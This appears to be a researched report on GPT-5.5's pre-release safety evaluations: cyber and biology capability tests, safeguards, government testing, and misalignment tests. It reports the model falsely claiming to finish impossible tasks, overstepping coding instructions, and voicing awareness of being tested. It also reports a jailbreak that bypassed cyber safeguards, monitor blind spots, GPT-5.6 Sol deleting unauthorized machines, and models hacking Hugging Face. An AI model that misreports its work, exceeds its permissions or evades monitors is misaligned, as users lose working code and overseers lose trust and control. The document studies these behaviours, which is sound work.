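OpenAI used these results to justify rating GPT-5.5 High but not Critical, since the model found credible flaws in such software but failed to exploit them. The case for High is stronger, because a success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. OpenAI tried hard to get GPT-5.5 to succeed, but acknowledged that longer runs, further training or a different harness could have revealed more.

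### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, first gave GPT-5.5 short challenges that each tested one skill. The model succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 92% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 54% at avoiding detection.

Irregular's longer scenarios were much harder. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 and GPT-5.4 solved 5, but their average success rates were only 26% and 9%. The cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7 even though GPT-5.5's tokens cost twice as much, so it must have used about a fifth as many tokens per success.

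Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 could substantially help a novice or moderately skilled attacker and might remove some bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. This conclusion closely matches OpenAI's definition of High. But Irregular saw obstacles to using the model in real attacks, including its weakness at keeping an operation hidden (operational security).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a smaller change. GPT-5.5 beat OpenAI's earlier models on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges and on a test of finding flaws. But CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly.

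### Was it as good as Claude Mythos Preview?

AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at expert-level tasks and Mythos on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos did so in 3 of 10.

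Other publications give different figures for the same tests. OpenAI's system card has lower results for GPT-5.5, and the AI Security Institute originally reported a higher score for Mythos. In May it published new results for both models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Publication | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, network completed | Mythos, network completed |
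|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation of Mythos | – | 73% | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 system card | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 | – |
| AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's May update | – | – | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

The differences for GPT-5.5 are small enough to be due to chance. The percentages all fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each. If that was the design, 66.7% and 71.4% are five successes apart out of 105 attempts, and GPT-5.5 led Mythos by three successes. The network results are even less precise. With two completions in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

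GPT-5.5 and Mythos were about equal in April, but Mythos was probably ahead by May. The most likely reason for Mythos's improvement is that AISI tested a newer version of it in May. The institute noted that a model can become notably more capable between releases. AISI may also have tested different versions of GPT-5.5.

The system card also reports a score of 71.4%, but that score is for GPT-5.4 and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% by the same measure.

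### What the simulated network left out

The simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. The model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos completed around 22 steps on average.

The simulation was easier than most real attacks because the attacker already had access to the network, there were no active defenders or security monitoring, and actions that would set off an alarm in a real company had no consequences. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks with weak security by itself once it was inside. The result is much weaker evidence that it could attack companies with good defenses, especially since it had a 54% success rate on Irregular's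 tests of avoiding detection.

In a second simulation, GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, it got stuck on the ordinary computer network that leads to that system. The failure is therefore little evidence about how well it could attack the industrial equipment itself. The newer version of Mythos completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

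The short tasks used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) were becoming too easy. AISI estimated that six of them would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos were well above that trend.

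In July, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes testers recorded in this period may overstate models' hacking skill.

### Tests of biological knowledge

OpenAI ran seven biology tests. GPT-5.5's results on six of them were mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.5's result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Better | Median expert, 22.1% |
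| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Experts' consensus answers, 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Worse | Experts' consensus answers, 80% |
| General biochemistry | 32.3% | GPT-5.4, 31.0% |
| Recognizing which designed proteins work | Minimal ability | OpenAI's threshold for concern, 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | Far worse | An 80% win rate against a free tool |

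The first two results are compatible because OpenAI used different expert baselines. In virology, it compared GPT-5.5 with the median expert, while on lab procedures it used experts' consensus answers, which are usually better than one person's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on the test of practical knowledge, slightly above the experts, so the more expensive version came closer to a worrying level of capability.

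SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's content filters off. On tests of expert knowledge, the later version beat all the human scores and was the best model or close to it. It also did well on tests where it worked as an agent, but it didn't surpass models already on the market. It refused so many requests on one of those agent tests that SecureBio couldn't draw firm conclusions.

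In open-ended conversations, the model consistently recognized high-risk requests and gave only brief, general answers. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around these refusals. It was concerned about gaps in how the model handled dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

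CAISI's tests also focused on experts. CAISI found no broad increase in abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. This suggests that GPT-5.5 added little to the existing risk.

The High level concerns novices, but OpenAI's seven tests measured GPT-5.5's own knowledge and skill, not how much more a novice could do with its help. A novice might not know what to ask, or might fail at the physical work even with good advice. The rating was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI hadn't shown that GPT-5.5 met the definition of High.

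### How the safeguards worked

OpenAI protected GPT-5.5 with several layers, so a harmful request that got past one could still fail at another. For cybersecurity, the main layers were:

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the model to turn down requests that would clearly enable harm, such as stealing passwords or spreading malicious software.
2. **Automated screening.** A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about cybersecurity. If it was, a second model compared the response with OpenAI's list of threats and blocked it if the risk was too high.
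3. **Account enforcement.** OpenAI reviewed accounts that showed repeated or serious signs of misuse, mostly by automated means but sometimes with human reviewers. It could then add monitoring, restrict what the user could do, or ban the account.

The screening became stricter with GPT-5.5. It limited large-scale automated searches for flaws and the combining of several flaws into one attack, unless the user had special permission. Legitimate security work also involves both, so some defenders lost useful help.

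Enforcement is harder on the API because one business account can serve thousands of people. Businesses could attach an identifier to each end user, which let OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI also arranged for some customers with heavy security-related traffic to keep flagged content for investigation or share information about threats.

The biology safeguards also combined refusals with automated screening. Expert testers got the model to give answers it should have refused, but the screening caught the serious cases. OpenAI then started a bounty program for outside researchers who find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many requests.

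After six hours of expert work, AISI found a cybersecurity jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI reported that this version blocked all the confirmed serious jailbreaks from its separate testing campaigns. That is good evidence that the safeguards stop techniques OpenAI had already seen, but an attacker could develop a new one. A criminal group or a government could easily spend six hours on this, although an attacker who experiments on an ordinary account risks losing it.

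### Trusted Access for Cyber

Security professionals often need help that looks harmful out of context. To confirm that a flaw is real, for example, they may have to write code that exploits it. Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's program for giving such people fewer refusals once it has checked who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

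| Version | Who it was for | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All customers | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and checking fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders, in a limited preview | Specialized work, such as authorized attacks to test a company's own defenses |

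GPT-5.5-Cyber became available on May 7 to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had released a similar version of GPT-5.4 in April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI set stricter conditions for users with greater access. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on extra account protection against phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their login details. Without this protection, a criminal could get around the identity checks by stealing a defender's account. OpenAI also monitored these users for misuse.

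### Should OpenAI have released GPT-5.5 so widely?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their most permissive security models, but OpenAI also sold the same underlying ability to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) described an urgent debate in Silicon Valley and the White House about keeping such models away from criminals, and the two companies' choices became part of it.

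The argument for broad release is that far more people defend computer systems than any company could select by hand. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid having to "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". In November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

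Restricting one model also achieves less if attackers have alternatives. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) cites an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more help from its user. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading models with downloadable weights were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Once these models are released, their developers can't take them back or force users to keep the safeguards.

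Supporters of restriction can also cite that short gap. If attackers will have similar abilities within months, defenders need that time to find and repair flaws first. The AI Security Institute calls this "preparation time". A public release shortens it if attackers can get past the safeguards. GPT-5.5 came out only about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so partners with Mythos had little time before a model of similar ability was on sale.

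Attackers may also put a new model to use faster than defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The disagreement depends largely on how well the safeguards worked. GPT-5.5's results can't show whether Anthropic's caution was unnecessary, as The Decoder suggests it might have been, because AISI ran its security tests on a version that refused fewer requests. Its scores therefore measure what the model could do with weaker safeguards. The public never had that ability if the safeguards worked, but skilled attackers did if the safeguards were as easy to bypass as they were in AISI's six-hour test.

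Later events support parts of both arguments. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked the rise largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. Restricting GPT-5.5 would not have affected the open models, but the illegal resellers are a sign that account checks, which OpenAI relied on, can fail. The NCSC didn't connect the rise to GPT-5.5 and said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

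### How much further GPT-6 models have gone

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's immediate successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, not Critical. In August, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

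By then AISI was building harder simulations. The most difficult, Zero Energy, follows many of the security practices experts recommend to companies. The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a route in for models to find, but Zero Energy's designers didn't deliberately include one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so GPT-5.5 would almost certainly have failed too.

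*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical level.

These tests had some of the same limits as the earlier ones. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the models did much better than GPT-5.5 had in the spring, when it completed an attack on a much weaker network in at most 3 of 10 attempts.

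## Did GPT-5.5 deceive users or overstep its instructions in tests?

GPT-5.5 both deceived users and overstepped its instructions in tests, on some measures more often than GPT-5.4. It falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. When OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions, GPT-5.5 overstepped its instructions slightly more often, but serious cases made up about 0.01% of the results for each model. Its record in ordinary ChatGPT conversations was mixed.

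Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its users or developers intended. The term covers anything from exaggerating how well a job went to secretly sabotaging it.

### Replaying real coding sessions

Many safety tests use situations chosen to provoke bad behavior, so they reveal little about how often it occurs in normal work. To estimate that, OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how the method works:

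1. OpenAI takes a real session and removes everything after one of the employee's messages.
2. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue from that point.
3. Another language model makes up realistic results for the commands they run.
4. A monitor, also a language model, reads each continuation and grades any misalignment from 0 to 4.

The third step is necessary because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. The simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

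In tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4. The system card says "several categories" were affected in one passage and "most categories" in another. Nearly all of the difference was at low severity. Both models reached severity level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

The card doesn't define these levels, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the levels of a similar, though not identical, scale. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

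Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions. If the system card's results come from a sample of that size, 0.01% is about 12 sessions per model. With so few cases, GPT-5.5's true rate of serious misbehavior could be anywhere from about half to twice GPT-5.4's. Finding no level 4 cases in 120,000 sessions would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 40,000, provided the monitor would have recognized them.

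OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by situation and type of harm to find out what had changed. Three of the faults that became significantly more common were:

- treating work that already existed as its own
- ignoring the user's limits on what kind of code changes it could make
- taking action when the user had only asked a question

For example, a user who asks why a function is slow might find that the agent has already rewritten it. Some reviewers complained instead that it was too cautious about changing code. Both can be true because its behavior varied with the task and the prompt.

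### What could the monitor miss?

The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of cases in two tests of deliberate sabotage. On 21 real sessions that OpenAI had labeled level 3, it gave a grade of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. The rate fell to 69% on 63 borderline sessions.

OpenAI also tested whether the monitor could detect kinds of misbehavior that its instructions didn't mention. OpenAI took known examples of a category and removed that category's description from the instructions. The monitor still graded 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it graded fewer than half of them at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review sessions graded 3 or 4, so they would probably miss more than half of the serious unfamiliar cases. OpenAI said it was developing extra checks to find unusual cases at levels 1 and 2.

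Mowshowitz compares this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlights. The monitor is good at finding flagrant examples of problems OpenAI already knows about, but its results are much weaker evidence that there are no other problems.

The system card reports that GPT-5.5's written reasoning was about as easy to monitor as that of earlier GPT-5 models, despite declines on two health tests. It also reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 at altering its reasoning on request.

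### Apollo Research's tests

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the final model. These are two of the results in OpenAI's system card:

| Behavior | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task | 10% | 7% | 29% |
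| Voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test | 11.7% | 17.3% | 22.1% |

The honest response to an impossible task is to say that it can't be done. A user who believes a false report may build on code that doesn't work. GPT-5.5 also reported unfinished work as complete in Every's rewriting test.

The 29% is the rate of lying on one task. Apollo found no deception on its other tests of covert action, which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing important information. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it adopted a stricter definition of lying for this task after it first published its GPT-5 results, so rates from different years may not be comparable.

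Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that did this could hide a dangerous ability from its developer. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50%, and it still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any task in this group.

### Why suspicion makes good results harder to read

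GPT-5.5 said it suspected it was being tested in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, and in none of the samples where it had no such reason. In some, it called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". It may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it had worked out what Apollo was looking for. Both explanations fit the score, but only the first would make the model trustworthy outside the test.

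Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so the 29% could overstate how often GPT-5.5 would lie about an impossible task in real work.

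The 22.1% includes only suspicion the model wrote down, so it may have recognized many more of the tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether samples came from a test or from real use. It classed as tests at least 98.9% of samples from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replays therefore seem to be better evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, although these figures are for chats with an older model.

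A lower rate of voiced suspicion isn't necessarily good news either, because a model may simply have stopped writing its suspicions down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model, voiced suspicion far less often than GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests. OpenAI used a broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, and found slightly more of this reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

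### Deception in ordinary ChatGPT use

OpenAI also replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. It removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each conversation, and used a language model to label the replies. Some kinds of deception became more common and others less. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often, but it was much less likely to invent tool results or present partial answers as complete. When he compared replay results for both models, he judged the overall change to be roughly zero.

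Williams and colleagues later checked the method by comparing its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with that model's real behavior after release. Their results, in cases per 100,000 replies, give an idea of how common each kind of deception is and how far off a forecast can be:

| Category | What the model does | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true although its reasoning indicates it isn't | 127 | 322 |
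| Misrepresented work | Claims to have done a task or answered a question when it hasn't | 281 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 339 | 247 |
| Lies about tools | Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 198 | 207 |
| Claimed experiences | Claims to have physical possessions, contacts or experiences | 15 | 35 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web | 2 | 35 |

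GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about 0.26% of real replies, compared with 7% of attempts at Apollo's impossible task. GPT-5.5's rate in real replies is unknown, but it was probably also far below its 29% rate in Apollo's test.

OpenAI's least certain result is for fabricated facts. This category includes a factual error only if the model's own reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. The replays suggested that these fabrications increased with GPT-5.5, but the removal of personal details may have caused some false alarms. For example, if a placeholder replaces a name, the model might identify the name as fake in its reasoning and still use it.

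OpenAI had still not settled the matter in July, when it said it had changed its replay method too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real use. It also acknowledged that the model it used to label fabricated facts was less precise than others, meaning a larger share of its flags were wrong.

Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but users can't learn from it whether GPT-5.5 really fabricated more facts. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 2.5 in this category, so the problem could also have been worse than OpenAI's figures suggested.

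### Was OpenAI right that the risk was low?

OpenAI concluded that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the misaligned tendencies or long-range autonomy needed to sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's systems. This conclusion concerns severe harm inside OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out the model frequently claiming to have finished work when it hasn't.

The evidence about the model's abilities is mixed. OpenAI cites tests such as Terminal-Bench, but GPT-5.5 scored high on that test, which does not suggest weakness. On Apollo's tests of sabotage skill it averaged 0.67, against 0.61 for the best earlier model tested, and it beat people on every hard task for which Apollo had human results. A better reason for confidence is OpenAI's observation that GPT-5.5 had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal during long internal work.

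Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it was compared with. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, but the comparison doesn't establish that the earlier models were safe. Apollo doesn't always reach a verdict, and in February it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

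Mowshowitz also thought GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose big new risks. He based this more on the overall picture, including users' reactions, than on OpenAI's tests, which he called "pretty thin". He expected the tests to catch misbehavior that made the model much less useful, but not to reliably catch dangerous misalignment that doesn't appear in everyday use.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the replay tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of older chats, instead. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also contains no agentic coding sessions, where overstepping can do the most damage.

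OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable for the spring of 2026, because its replays, Apollo's tests and early users' experience all supported it. The evidence is much weaker on harm that is very rare or that a model conceals. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

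The small rise in overstepping continued with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of staff coding sessions, OpenAI found that it took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI also monitored the model's real use inside the company and found increases of similar size, which is some evidence that the replay method works. In one case, a user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was part of the cause.

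A later model with fewer incidents of this kind would not necessarily be safer. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehavior could make it more concerned, because models might have learned to evade the monitors. It said that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

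## What part did governments play in testing GPT-5.5 before release?

An American and a British government body both tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and neither could have blocked or delayed the launch. Two months later, the US government had a larger role in the release of GPT-5.6, which began as a limited preview at the government's request. Testing before release is still officially voluntary in the United States, and lawmakers disagree about whether to require it.

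### Who tested what

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cybersecurity abilities and tried to get past its safeguards against misuse.

CAISI and AISI each received a near-final version of the model and at least one other version that refused fewer requests, according to OpenAI's system card. Testers need a less restricted version because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is capable of the task. CAISI's security experts worked mainly with the launch version and switched when it refused. In biology, CAISI and other US agencies examined whether the model could give experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios that matter for national security, and CAISI found modest gains at most. AISI ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest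 models it had tested on cyberattack tasks.

AISI found a way past the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI changed them. But a configuration fault in the version OpenAI supplied kept AISI from verifying the final setup. OpenAI launched the model without that check, and no agreement with AISI is known to have required it to wait.

AISI published its full report on April 30, a week after the launch. On launch day, the public had only OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings.

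### What power did the testers have?

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 under an agreement with OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It signed agreements with three more companies twelve days after GPT-5.5's release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary.

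NIST presents all this as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and doesn't mention any power to stop a release. AISI had no such power because it is a research body, not a regulator.

The decision to launch GPT-5.5 was therefore OpenAI's alone. The Commerce Department might in theory have intervened through export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models seven weeks later. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls that step unprecedented, so OpenAI had little reason to expect it in April.

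### How the White House came to want early access

On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. It changed direction after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes two ideas then under discussion. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first, without being able to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a rule that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them.

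Trump refused to sign a draft order on May 21 because he feared it could make the United States lose ground to China, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, but some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

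The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with four parts:

1. The government develops a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on will count.
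3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.5 would have qualified. The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so a model whose main danger is biological might not be covered. CAISI's agreements cover more than cyber ability, as its work on GPT-5.5 shows.

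OpenAI said within days that it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6

The government soon went further than its order. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its new Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the directive but took the models offline. The German broadcaster DW reported that the department later lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

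Less than two weeks after that directive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, according to The Information. The preview began on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names, received feedback on them, and gave access first to customers the government had approved.

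OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It agreed to take part because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI released the model generally two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

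The official was probably right legally, because the June order rules out compulsory clearance. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to accept a request. Quartz (2026) noted that drawing up a list of customers with the government went beyond the voluntary review in the order Trump had signed.

The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human safety testing before the general launch anyway, so it is unclear how much the government's request delayed it.

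### The case for required testing

The main argument for a legal requirement is that, without one, companies judge their own products. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, made this argument in a September letter to the Senate, which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other organizations also signed. The signers want the government to set binding safety standards, and they want independent auditors to check models. They argue that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

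The testing of GPT-5.5 supports the case for a legal requirement. The independent check was useful because outside experts found a weakness in the safeguards, which OpenAI then tried to fix. But the experts had no right to check whether the fix worked. A legal requirement might have made OpenAI supply a working version before launch.

The other main argument for government testing is national security. Government experts can test a model against classified information that a company doesn't have. Early access also gives them time to warn the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the June order for this reason and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

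Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, despite its dispute with the Commerce Department. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's public position was more limited. It wanted a "repeatable process for future model releases" and was helping the administration develop one.

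Supporters of regulation also point to incidents from the summer. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases. These incidents are good evidence that advanced models can cause harm, but weaker evidence that a test just before public release would help. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and a pre-release review would come too late to prevent that. The September letter therefore also calls for checks before a company uses a model internally.

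### The case against

The most obvious drawback of a government review before release is delay. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4, so the 90-day review in the May draft would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases. A 30-day review would have filled about 60% of it. Some of that time can overlap with the developer's own tests, as it did with GPT-5.6. But a long review would still keep customers on older models for longer, and companies in countries without such a rule could catch up.

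Defenders also have to wait, unless they are trusted partners with early access. A small software company with no contacts in Washington is unlikely to be one.

Every review also adds another place from which a model could leak. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be valuable to a criminal group or a foreign government. The order therefore makes early access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The framework that followed adds high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses each model, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

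It is also uncertain whether the government has enough skilled testers. CAISI has completed about 40 evaluations, or about two a month if they all took place after its first agreements in August 2024. It now has agreements with five developers, and GPT-5.6 alone came in three sizes. A voluntary program can skip a model when its staff are busy, but a shortage of testers would delay releases if testing were mandatory.

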